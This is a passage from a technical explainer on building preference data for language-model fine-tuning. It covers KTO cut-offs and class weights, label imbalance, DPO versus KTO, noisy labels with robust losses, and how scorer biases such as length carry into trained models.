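At 0.95, the model earned a reward so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from. According to the paper, nearly every estimate earns the reward below about 0.80, so the reward no longer separates good estimates from bad ones. Both problems match the factor $p(1-p)$, which goes to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The decline from 0.85 to 0.90 may look worse than it was, because a higher threshold also made the test harder if the test used the same threshold as the training reward. The main experiments used 0.88, even though 0.85 had the higher result.

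Bands that are very far apart can also make the labels too easy to separate. *Less Data, Better Alignment* reports a final KTO training loss of 0.037 and notes that this shows only that the labels are easy to separate, not that the model generalises. With class weights of 1, a loss of 0.037 means that the number inside $\sigma$ is about 3.3 and the gradient factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ has fallen from 0.25 to 0.036, so KTO has almost stopped learning. Similarly, in the DPO experiments with hundreds of candidates, using the very lowest-scoring answers as the rejected ones gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. It is unknown whether such answers are equally poor choices for KTO's undesirable label.

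Without a direct test, it makes sense to set the cut-off using a small sample of answers that people have rated. The team can check what share of answers just above and just below the cut-off deserve their label, and drop the score range where that share is close to half.

### Balancing the two labels

A fixed cut-off rarely gives equal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the class weights so that

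$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Prompts A and B with a cut-off of 6.5 give 12 desirable answers and 4 undesirable ones. With $\lambda_D$ at 1, the ratio is $12/(4\lambda_U) = 3/\lambda_U$, so $\lambda_U$ should be between 2 and 3. For tasks where avoiding bad answers matters more than producing good ones, such as preventing toxic language, they suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better.

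The weights correct only the overall balance between desirable and undesirable answers, not the balance within each prompt. In this example, all four undesirable answers belong to prompt A, so raising $\lambda_U$ to 3 makes them count more and still leaves prompt B with none. At the first step on an unfiltered sample from the reference model, the average gradient is proportional to $\lambda_D + \lambda_U$, so the weights change its size but not its direction. They matter more once the policy has moved away from the reference model, or when the data is filtered or off-policy.

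Ethayarajh and colleagues found the range by experiment. Their results for a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on equal numbers of both labels with $\lambda_U$ set to 1, show how loose it is. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HumanEval tests a model's ability to write short programs.

| $\lambda_D$ (equal to the ratio here) | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
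| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

A ratio of 1.33 lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 7.2 points even though it is within the recommended range, while a ratio of 0.75, which is outside the range, lowered it by only 2.0. Giving desirable and undesirable examples equal total weight is a sensible starting point.

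### How much imbalance KTO tolerates

KTO appeared robust to imbalanced labels in 2024 tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues. They removed 90% of the desirable answers from the training data for Llama-7B, which left one for every ten undesirable answers. With $\lambda_D$ raised to 13.33, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full pairs.

They also kept only one answer per prompt. On OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, this removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the ones that would have been used for supervised fine-tuning.

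| Training of Mistral-7B | Win rate (%), with 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| None | 52.5 ± 3.7 |
| DPO | 60.0 ± 3.7 |
| KTO, all answers | 65.2 ± 3.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 63.1 ± 3.6 |

The intervals for DPO and for KTO with one answer overlap, so this is better evidence that KTO keeps most of its benefit than that it beats DPO. The researchers labelled answers by comparing them with others to the same prompt and discarded the others only afterwards, so the test doesn't show that a pipeline can sample just one answer per prompt. Such a pipeline has no other answer to compare with, so it must use a fixed cut-off or a checker.

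In 2025 experiments, Guo, Li and Chen trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH, a set of about 170,000 pairs of assistant replies. They first split the pairs into separate replies and discarded 99% of those with one label, then weighted the rare label so that both labels had the same total weight. A judge compared the trained models' answers with the preferred replies in the dataset.

| Data kept | KTO win rate (%) |
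|---|---|
| 1% of desirable answers, all undesirable answers | 22.56 |
| All desirable answers, 1% of undesirable answers | 48.33 |

With few desirable answers, the model produced many repeated and meaningless tokens. The researchers raised beta tenfold and a hundredfold to keep the policy closer to the reference model, but performance stayed poor. With their own loss, PRO, strengthening a separate penalty raised the win rate from 5.57% to 57.21% on the same data, so the few desirable answers were enough to learn from.

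Part of the problem is that the weights balance the whole dataset but not each batch. With one desirable answer per hundred undesirable ones and batches of 64, about 53% of batches contain no desirable answer. In the 2024 test, with a ratio of one to ten and batches of 32, about 5% of batches had none. That could explain why KTO still worked with 90% of the desirable answers removed but not with 99% removed.

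Uneven batches can't explain why the two rows of the table differ, because batches were just as uneven when undesirable answers were rare. The rows probably differ because a batch of desirable answers works much like fine-tuning on good examples, while a batch of undesirable answers only pushes the policy away from those answers. Both experiments used answers from other sources, so the limits may be different for a model's own samples.

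*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same asymmetry in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. When the researchers varied the ratio of the labels and kept the total weights equal, removing desirable answers hurt performance much more than removing undesirable ones.

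If a cut-off leaves few desirable answers, discarding some undesirable ones or sampling more answers is safer than giving the desirable ones a very large weight. Having more desirable than undesirable answers is less worrying.

### The reference point with unequal labels

Imbalance also affects the estimate of $z_0$, which KTO computes from mismatched prompts and answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the policy may learn to make undesirable answers less likely after any prompt, which makes the estimate too low. In a batch of mostly undesirable answers, the estimate can drop to its minimum of zero.

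Some later methods instead use the average log-ratio of the correctly matched answers in the batch. Jindal and colleagues did this because the usual estimate would have taken too much computation for their model. Compared with using no reference point, it raised the win rate against the starting model by 5.3 to 9.3 points. This doesn't show that the batch average is better than KTO's own estimate.

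A simple average of implicit rewards moves towards whichever label is more common. Suppose desirable answers average +0.4 and undesirable ones −0.6. The overall average is −0.1 with equal numbers of each, but falls to −0.51 with ten undesirable answers for each desirable one. Ma and colleagues keep a separate running average for each label and take the midpoint, which stays at −0.1 whatever the ratio.

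In the personalisation experiments, the joint average made results worse when the two labels had unequal numbers of examples. With little data from the target user and 1.5 times as much from other people, the model did worse than with plain fine-tuning. Using a separate average for each label largely fixed this. The loss in these experiments differs from KTO's and the imbalance was mild, so the method still needs to be tested on KTO with ratios such as one to ten.

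### Choosing between DPO and KTO data

When each preference pair is split into a desirable row and an undesirable row, KTO's first update moves the policy in the same direction as DPO's first update on the original pairs. Both methods raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected answer with equal strength. They diverge only later, as their gradient weights change in different ways.

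Neither DPO nor KTO consistently performs better when the two are compared on the same data. Guo, Li and Chen trained the Mistral model with each method on UltraFeedback pairs, using the best of several beta settings for each.

| Benchmark | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.98 |
| IFEval | 19.2 | 25.7 |
| ARC (school science questions) | 61.8 | 55.4 |
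| TruthfulQA | 43.5 | 41.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 32.0 | 33.0 |

Both methods used the same learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO usually works best with a learning rate 2 to 10 times DPO's, so the table may understate how well KTO can perform.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, trained a 15-billion-parameter coding model on programs and tests it had written. They labeled each program by whether it passed a test, but the tests were often wrong. With a plain selection of programs, accuracy on HumanEval's 164 problems fell from 72.0% to 70.1% under DPO and to 62.8% under KTO. The model solved 15 fewer problems after KTO training.

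They then selected examples more carefully, combining the program that passed the most tests with the hardest test it passed for the desirable example, and a program that passed few tests with an easy test it failed for the undesirable one. Accuracy rose to 74.4% with DPO and 73.8% with KTO, and the two methods were also within 1.4 points of each other on all the other benchmarks.

When checked with tests from a much larger model, only 45.1% of the programs chosen by the plain selection were correct, compared with 23.1% of the rejected ones. This may explain why the plain selection hurt KTO more than DPO. DPO only requires the chosen program to be better than the rejected one it is paired with, while KTO treats every program marked desirable as good in itself, and most of them were incorrect. But the careful selection raised the share of correct chosen programs only to 51.9%, so this is probably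 not the whole explanation.

*Bathys* compared KTO and DPO for agents, using data from one pool of attempts, and found that KTO produced the stronger and more stable model. It used equal class weights and a beta of 0.1. This is the most recent comparison on shared data, but it covers only one system, and the attempts were long and could fail in many unrelated ways.

KTO may also help when two answers are nearly identical. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) attributes DPO's failure on its software tool calls to the similarity between the right and wrong versions, which often differed by a single parameter value. Splitting such a pair for KTO doesn't remove the problem, since the gradients of the shared text still cancel at the start, but it may limit the damage. If both answers lose probability together, KTO's gradient shrinks as their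 rewards move away from $z_0$, while DPO's weight stays high because it depends only on the difference between the rewards.

DPO pairs are a more natural choice than KTO labels for a pipeline that samples several answers per prompt and scores them with a reward model. They use the ranking of answers to the same prompt, which is the most reliable part of the scores, and they need no cut-off or class weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues also expect DPO to work better when preferences are clean and consistent, because KTO may learn too little from difficult examples. They suggest training KTO with a lower beta and more epochs to reduce that risk.

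KTO suits scorers whose results are meaningful without comparing answers, such as a checker or a rubric with essential criteria. It also fits user ratings of single answers, and it can use a good answer even when there is no bad one to pair it with. A team that hasn't decided between DPO and KTO should store every candidate with its score, because it can derive pairs or labels from the scores later but can't recover the scores from either.

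## Errors in the scores and what they do to training

A scorer that is right on average still misjudges individual answers. A judge may score the same answer differently on a second run, a checker may pass a lucky guess, human raters disagree, and a forced choice between equally good answers is random. These random errors flip labels, but they partly cancel out over many examples, unlike a consistent bias toward long answers.

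### How often scorers and people disagree

In recent measurements, models disagreed with roughly 20% to 30% of human labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), a method for deciding which pairs people should label, a model's preferences contradicted 25% of the human labels in Anthropic-HH and 20% of those in a dataset of Reddit summaries. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite earlier work estimating that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic-HH are wrong.

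Reward models tend to agree with labels less often on close pairs. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) split 128 Anthropic-HH pairs by how far a small language model already ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one, then compared a reward model's preferences with the labels. The reward model agreed with the label on 82.8% of the well-separated pairs and 59.4% of the others, or 71% overall. This gap may be inflated, because the small model already agreed with the label on the well-separated pairs.

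Scorers often disagree with each other. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) found that the reward model UltraRM and GPT-4.1-mini agreed on 69% of 512 prompts. They also asked GPT-4.1 which of two preference pairs showed the stronger preference. It called 7.9% of these comparisons ties and matched the order implied by UltraFeedback's scores in 75.4% of the rest. The size of a score gap is therefore also uncertain, which matters for any method that uses it.

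### A model of random error

Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For two answers drawn at random, the difference in scores then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2}$ with the difference in true quality. Two jointly normal variables with mean zero and correlation $\rho$ have opposite signs with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. Here that is 45°/180°, so the scores rank 25% of random pairs in the wrong order.

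For other error sizes, let $R$ be the scores' reliability, the share of their variance that comes from true quality. The flip rate is then

$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt{R}$$

Equal variances mean a reliability of 0.5, close to the 0.47 estimated earlier for a single human rating in HelpSteer2. A single rating would flip the order of 26% of random pairs, and the average of three ratings (reliability 0.73) would flip 17%. Scores with a reliability of 0.9 would still flip 10%.

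The model also helps interpret the measured disagreements, where either side may be wrong. If a scorer and a person make independent errors of the same size and disagree on 25% of pairs, each flips about 18%. Two such scorers that each flip 25% would agree on 67% of random pairs, close to the 69% that Chittepu and colleagues measured. Scorers that share some errors can agree this often even if they each flip more than 25%.

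A wider score gap makes a flip less likely. With equal variances and a score gap of $g$ standard deviations of true quality, the probability of a flip is $\Phi(-g/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Score gap | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the label is flipped | 50% | 31% | 16% | 7% | 2% |

But an answer can get an extreme score because it is good, because the scoring error favored it, or both, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a large positive error. When true quality and error have equal variances, error accounts for half of a score's distance from the mean on average. The next table gives averages, again in standard deviations of true quality.

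| Candidates | Score of the best-scored answer | Its true quality | Flipped pairs, best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 8% |
| 8 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 4% |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.4% |
| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 0.02% |

In this model, more candidates still give better chosen answers and fewer flips. A perfect scorer would pick answers with an average quality of 1.16 from pools of 5 and 2.75 from pools of 200, so the noisy scorer gets 71% of the possible improvement at either size. But its score gaps are on average twice the true differences. Standard DPO ignores the size of the gap, so this error does it no harm. A soft target calculated from the raw gap would be too confident, so its scale $\gamma$ should be about half the value that would suit error-free scores.

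Suppose a pipeline creates KTO labels by marking the top-scoring share $q$ of answers desirable and the lowest-scoring share $q$ undesirable. A label counts as wrong if the answer's true quality lies on the other side of the median. If true quality and scoring error have equal variances, a share $q/2$ of the labels is wrong. Labelling every answer gives 25% wrong labels, and keeping only the top and bottom quarters gives 12.5%.

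### Where the model breaks down

The most doubtful assumption is that errors are normally distributed, because real scorers sometimes fail badly. Suppose the scorer wrongly adds 10 points to 1% of answers. A pool of 5 contains such an answer 5% of the time, and a pool of 200 contains one 87% of the time. When one is present, it nearly always gets the top score, although on average it is no better than the rest. The true quality of the top-scoring answer falls from 0.78 with 5 candidates to 0.59 with 200. Rare but very large errors can therefore make a bigger pool worse, and the same applies to the low end, where the rejected answers come from.

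The model also assumes the same reliability for every prompt. In the earlier example, prompt A's scores had a standard deviation of 1.72 and prompt B's only 0.40. A scoring error with a standard deviation of 0.4 would account for about 5% of the variance in prompt A's scores and all of it in prompt B's. A single flip rate for a whole dataset can therefore average over some pairs that are reliably ordered and others that are ordered at random.

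Errors are also correlated when candidates resemble each other. If the scorer makes the same error on two similar answers, the shared part cancels when they are compared in a pair, so it doesn't harm DPO. With KTO, each score is compared to a fixed cut-off, so the shared error remains and can mislabel both answers.

### How DPO and KTO respond to flipped labels

At the start of training, both losses give flipped examples the same weight as correct ones. That changes once the policy has learned the right order from most of the data. Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped, and the policy has reached an implicit reward difference of 2 in the correct direction on every pair. For KTO, suppose beta times the distance from $z_0$ is also 2 in the correct direction.

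| Loss | Weight of a correct example | Weight of a flipped example | Flipped examples' share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at the start | equal | equal | 10% |
| DPO, later | 0.119 | 0.881 | 45% |
| KTO, later | 0.105 | 0.105 | 10% |

DPO gives the most weight to examples that the policy ranks against the label, which by this point in training are the flipped ones. If 20% of the labels were flipped, those examples would have 65% of the weight. Under KTO, flipped examples keep their original share, but the policy also learns little from correct answers to which it assigns very low probability.

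Chittepu and colleagues show that fitting more of the labels doesn't necessarily make a model write better. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with a DPO variant that makes stronger preferences produce larger differences in implicit reward. One version represented every preference equally, so many of its comparisons were among weak ones. It predicted 80.0% of held-out UltraFeedback labels, compared with 71.2% for ordinary DPO, and its answers beat ordinary DPO's 57.8% of the time. Another version sampled strong preferences more often. It predicted only 71.1% of the labels, but its answers beat ordinary DPO's 62.4% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that the first version overfitted noisy, weak preferences.

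### KTO's theorem on contradictory preferences

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a result for labels that contradict each other. Suppose the data for one prompt compares only two answers, $a$ and $b$, and a share $p$ of the comparisons, more than half, favours $a$. The DPO loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(b\mid x)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}$$

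If the reference model favours $b$ strongly enough, the trained policy still writes $b$ more often, against the majority. The KTO loss on the same data, with both class weights equal to $\lambda$, is

$$\lambda\Big[1 - (2p-1)\big(\sigma(u_a) - \sigma(u_b)\big)\Big]$$

where $u$ is beta times an answer's distance from the reference point. This falls whenever $a$ becomes more likely or $b$ less likely, so the best KTO policy always writes $a$.

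How much this matters depends on beta. With beta at 0.1 and a 60% majority, the DPO policy favors the minority answer $b$ only if the reference model made $b$ at least 58 times as likely as $a$. With a 51% majority, a factor of 1.5 is enough. But a majority that narrow may be due to chance, and KTO would then give all the probability to an answer that is hardly better than the other.

The theorem assumes that the majority is right, that training reaches the minimum and that the policy can set each answer's probability freely. The proof also ignores any movement of the reference point. Most importantly, the theorem requires several judgments of the same two answers, as when many people vote. A pipeline that scores each answer once gives only one judgment per pair, so only similar examples from other prompts can counteract a flipped label.

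### Changing the loss

One remedy keeps all the labels and builds a flip rate $e$ into the loss. Write $L(w,l)$ for the DPO loss with the pair as labelled and $L(l,w)$ for the loss with the two answers swapped. Label smoothing mixes them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-e)\,L(w,l) + e\,L(l,w)$$

Label smoothing sets a soft target of $1-e$ for every pair, so with $e$ at 0.1 the loss is lowest when the chosen response's implicit reward is 2.2 higher than the rejected one's. Smoothing limits how confident the policy becomes but doesn't remove the effect of flipped labels.

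The corrected loss, often called robust DPO or rDPO, subtracts the swapped term instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(w,l) - e\,L(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

Consider a pair whose true loss is $L$ and whose swapped loss is $L'$. Its label is right with probability $1-e$ and flipped with probability $e$, so the average of the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-e)\big[(1-e)L - eL'\big] + e\big[(1-e)L' - eL\big]}{1-2e} = \frac{(1-e)^2 - e^2}{1-2e}\,L = L$$

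On average, training therefore behaves as if the labels were clean, because correctly labelled pairs keep some weight even after the policy has learned them. With $e$ at 0.2, a pair that the policy ranks very confidently as labelled has a weight of 0.33, and one that it ranks very confidently against the label has a weight of 1.33. The 80% of labels that are correct and the 20% that are wrong then push equally hard in opposite directions, since 80% of 0.33 equals 20% of 1.33. However, this balance holds only on average, and the loss on a single pair has no lower limit.

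The correction also requires knowing the flip rate, and it assumes that the rate is the same for every pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most human annotation. At 0.5 the denominator is zero, since the labels then contain no information.

At the start of training, smoothing multiplies DPO's gradient by $1-2e$ and the correction divides it by $1-2e$. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel constant factors in the gradient, so neither loss differs much from DPO until the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected outputs have moved apart.

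A third option doesn't need the flip rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ is always the same constant $K$. With random flips, the average loss becomes

$$(1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m) = (1-2e)\,\ell(m) + eK$$

For some losses, randomly flipping a fraction $e$ of the preference labels only scales the expected loss and adds a constant, so the same policy minimises it as long as $e$ is below 0.5. One such loss is $1-\sigma(m)$, which applies KTO's curve to a pair with reward margin $m$. The same holds for randomly flipped KTO labels if the class weights are equal and the reference point $z_0$ is fixed. This explains KTO's tolerance of noise better than its fading gradient alone.

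Nishimori and colleagues also prove that when a judge's errors depend on which answer comes first, shuffling the pairs gives the same average loss as random flips. For example, if a judge is always right when the first answer is better and wrong half the time when the second is better, the shuffled pairs have the same average loss as data with 25% random flips. All of these proofs assume that errors don't depend on the answers' content.

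### Weighting pairs and tokens

Reliability weights let the correction vary from pair to pair. In Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, each pair has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and its loss is

$$-\log\big[w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m)\big] + \text{penalty}(w)$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 gives the pair no effect on training, and 0 reverses the label. The penalty is zero at 1 and grows as the weight falls, up to a limit. Training alternates between updating the policy and recalculating the weights. A pair keeps its full weight if the policy's ranking matches the label or contradicts it only mildly. With the settings Luo and colleagues used for a language model, a pair whose label the policy contradicts by two standard deviations drops to a weight of 0.66 on the first pass. If one standard deviation equals one unit of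 implicit reward, this drop reduces the pair's pull on the policy from 0.88 to 0.09.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, treat every label as a blend of three possibilities (clean, flipped and tied), with weights proportional to

$$a_{\text{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau}, \qquad a_{\text{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau}, \qquad a_{\text{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau_{\text{tie}}}$$

Here $z$ is the pair's difference in implicit reward after standardisation, the constants $a$ are starting weights, and each $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights respond. The clean part uses the DPO loss, the flipped part uses the swapped loss, and the tied part uses $\log(1+e^{|m|})$, which is lowest when the two implicit rewards are equal. Training begins with plain DPO because the differences contain no information at first. Standardisation subtracts the running average, which is a weakness because a pair that the policy ranks as labelled,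 but by a smaller margin than average, then counts as evidence of a flip.

Zhu and colleagues adjust individual tokens. Their loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\sum_t w_t\delta_t)$, where $\delta_t$ is the difference between the two answers' log-ratios at position $t$, and

$$w_t = \gamma\,e^{-\rho\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})}$$

$F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ are the percentile ranks, within the batch, of the probabilities the policy gives to the chosen and rejected tokens. A position gets less weight when the rejected token is much more likely than the chosen one. With the method's settings ($\rho$ at 0.3 and $\gamma$ at 1.5), a rejected token at the 90th percentile and a chosen one at the 40th give a weight of 1.29, and the reverse gives 1.74. The method compares tokens at the same position, but the 50th token of one answer has no particular relation to the 50th token of another. The weights also centre on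 about 1.5 instead of 1, which acts much like a larger beta and could explain part of any improvement.

### Relabelling and dropping pairs

Changing the data is simpler than changing the loss. *RLTHF* reversed the human labels that its model contradicted, 25% in one dataset and 20% in the other, and trained with DPO on both the original and relabelled data. The relabelled data gave higher win rates against the SFT model in both cases. The reversals must have corrected more labels than they made wrong, or at least made the labels more consistent.

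There is a limit to what anyone can detect from a single label. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knows the true Bradley-Terry gap $d$ between two answers will misclassify a label as clean or flipped with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

if flipped and clean labels are equally common to begin with. That is 33% for a gap of 0.7, 12% for a gap of 2 and 0.3% for a gap of 5.8. A surprising label on a close pair isn't good evidence of a mistake, so reversing it makes little sense. Dropping the pair or getting another opinion is better.

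Under the equal-variance model, a second scorer lowers the flip rate if its errors are independent of the first's. If each scorer flips 25% of random pairs, keeping only the pairs on which they agree lowers the flip rate to 12.5% but discards a third of the data. Averaging their scores keeps every pair and lowers the flip rate to about 20%. Real scorers share errors, so both flip rates are optimistic.

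### Experiments with injected flips

To test these remedies, researchers reverse a known share of the labels at random. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for two epochs on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with three runs per setting. They supplied the injected flip rate to the smoothed and corrected losses. They then used a reward model to compare each trained model's answers with those from DPO on the original labels. The table gives the win rates in percent.

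| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing | | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Corrected loss | | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| Clean, flipped or tied | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability weights | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The methods in the last two rows do no worse as more labels are flipped. This is surprising because flipping 30% of the labels removes a lot of information, and the methods probably don't manage it by finding the flipped pairs. Luo and colleagues found that the share of the clean, flipped or tied method's corrections that fell on flipped pairs was 10%, 20% and 30% at the three flip rates, the same as random placement would give. Reliability weights did better, with 26% to 51%, but both methods reached the same win rates. Both also beat DPO when no flips were injected, so some of their advantage may come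 from restraining the policy in general.

Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' answers with reference answers.

| Loss | Anthropic-HH, 0% flipped | Anthropic-HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Label smoothing | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
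| Corrected loss | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| $1-\sigma(m)$ | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

Here DPO lost only about five points with 40% of the labels reversed. This may partly be because comparing outputs with fixed reference answers is less sensitive than comparing them directly with those of a clean-label model, and because a single epoch gives less opportunity to memorise wrong labels. Smoothing and correction made no real difference, perhaps because the implicit rewards hadn't moved far enough apart. The symmetric loss was already ahead before any labels were reversed, and reversing them increased its lead from 3.0 to 5.2 points on UltraFeedback.

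The effects were larger in other tests. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), which weights pairs by their uncertainty, DPO's win rate on GSM8K fell from 58.7% to 42.1% with 30% of the labels flipped, while the weighted version fell from 62.8% to 51.3%. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on data with 30% flips and got a win rate of 56.8% with DPO, 60.5% with smoothing, 62.1% with the corrected loss and 67.6% with token weights. Two methods that filter the data reached 60.7% and 64.8%.

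Smoothing therefore helped in one of these studies, had no effect in another and hurt in the third. The corrected loss never caused clear harm, but in Luo and colleagues' tests it recovered only part of what DPO lost, even when it was given the injected flip rate. The methods that vary the correction by pair or token look better, although most of the evidence for them comes from the teams that invented them.

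The injected-flip tests by Luo, Nishimori and Zhu and their colleagues did not include KTO. The nearest evidence comes from Cho, Ahn and Yun, who ran a version of KTO for pairs on UltraFeedback's ordinary labels. On UltraFeedback prompts, it won 47.5% and 49.6% of comparisons with DPO for two Qwen models and 56.5% for Phi-2. The theory and the results for $1-\sigma(m)$ make an advantage for KTO under noise plausible, but these results don't establish it.

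### Whether random flips resemble real errors

One way injected flips differ from a scorer's own mistakes is that they are added to errors already in the data. If 25% of the original labels are wrong and a researcher flips 20% of all labels at random, the total error rate is 35% rather than 45%, because some flips correct wrong labels. A corrected loss that assumes a 20% error rate then corrects too little. Existing errors could also explain why robust methods sometimes beat DPO on supposedly clean labels.

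Random label flips are equally common on obvious and close pairs, whereas real errors are concentrated on pairs with similar answers. A reversed label on an obvious pair trains the model to prefer a clearly worse answer, but it is easy to spot. Zhu and colleagues tested both kinds of error at an overall rate of 40%. DPO's win rate was about the same with random flips (53.4%) as with flips concentrated on close pairs (53.5%), but three robust methods each did 3 to 4 points worse with the concentrated flips. At a 40% error rate, labels on most pairs are close to random with either kind of error, so the difference may be larger at realistic rates.

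Im and Li's theory uses a simplified model in which prompts form two groups with opposite preferred answers. If the groups are well separated and there are enough examples, the error on new examples stays near zero until the flip rate approaches 50%. If the groups overlap, the number of examples needed to keep the error low rises steeply with the flip rate. Candidates sampled from one model are more like the overlapping case.

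The most important difference is that a real scorer repeats its mistakes. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) studies noise that depends on the content of the answers and comes from several sources. Luo and colleagues simulated something similar by flipping labels according to a feature unrelated to true quality. The angle between a model's learned preference and the true one was 0.15 radians with correct labels, 0.38 with random flips and 0.59 with flips tied to the feature. The best robust method reduced the last figure only to 0.57.

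Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, found the same weakness when they trained Pythia-2.8B on pairs with flips that depended on answer length. Once 20% of the pairs were flipped, Dr.DPO, a robust method that reweights whole pairs, ranked test pairs less accurately than plain DPO. The accuracy of their own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking a small change to the model could easily reverse, declined more gradually.

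Flip rates of 20% to 40% are probably too high for a pipeline that samples its own answers. In the equal-variance model, a scorer that gets 25% of random pairs wrong flips only about 4% of pairs when the best of eight candidates is paired with the worst. Ordinary DPO is a reasonable choice for such data. Robust losses can help more when a pipeline keeps many close pairs or when the labels come from single human votes.

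## Unwanted traits that the data teaches

Random scoring errors partly cancel over thousands of pairs, but a scorer's consistent preference for something other than quality doesn't. If the chosen answers are on average longer, more heavily formatted or more confident than the rejected ones, training pushes the policy towards that trait, because neither DPO nor KTO receives any information about why the scorer preferred an answer.

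Selecting answers with extreme scores makes a consistent bias stronger. Suppose that, among the candidates for a prompt, scores have a correlation of 0.2 with length, and lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens. If both are normally distributed, the chosen answer will be on average 20 tokens longer than the rejected one for each standard deviation between their scores. The table shows the effect of pairing the best answer with the worst.

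| Candidates per prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap, in standard deviations | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Extra length of the chosen answer, in tokens | 23 | 41 | 57 | 71 | 83 |
| Pairs in which the chosen answer is longer | 56% | 62% | 66% | 69% | 72% |

More candidates make random label flips rarer but increase the difference in length. Some of that difference may be legitimate, since longer answers are sometimes better.

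### How a preference for length becomes longer outputs

An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so it can change more when the answer is long. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a chosen answer of 400 tokens gains 4 and a rejected one of 200 tokens gains 2. With beta at 0.1, that alone lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.598. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) concludes that DPO's gradient encourages verbosity when chosen answers are systematically longer, and suggests dividing by length as a remedy. Even with this division, training makes the stop token less likely at the point where a short rejected answer ends, so the policy learns to keep writing.

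Human labels, like a model's, can teach a model to write longer answers. In *BA-DPO* (2026), DPO on the human preference dataset MultiPref made answers 96 tokens longer than the reference model's for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 68 tokens longer for one with 8 billion.

A model can also learn to write shorter answers when the chosen answers tend to be shorter. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used DPO to make a model write more like people speak. The chosen answer was the shorter one in 68% of the pairs whose labels the study kept. After training on 240 pairs, the model's median answer was 75 characters long, although the prompt specified about 300.

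### Matching the lengths

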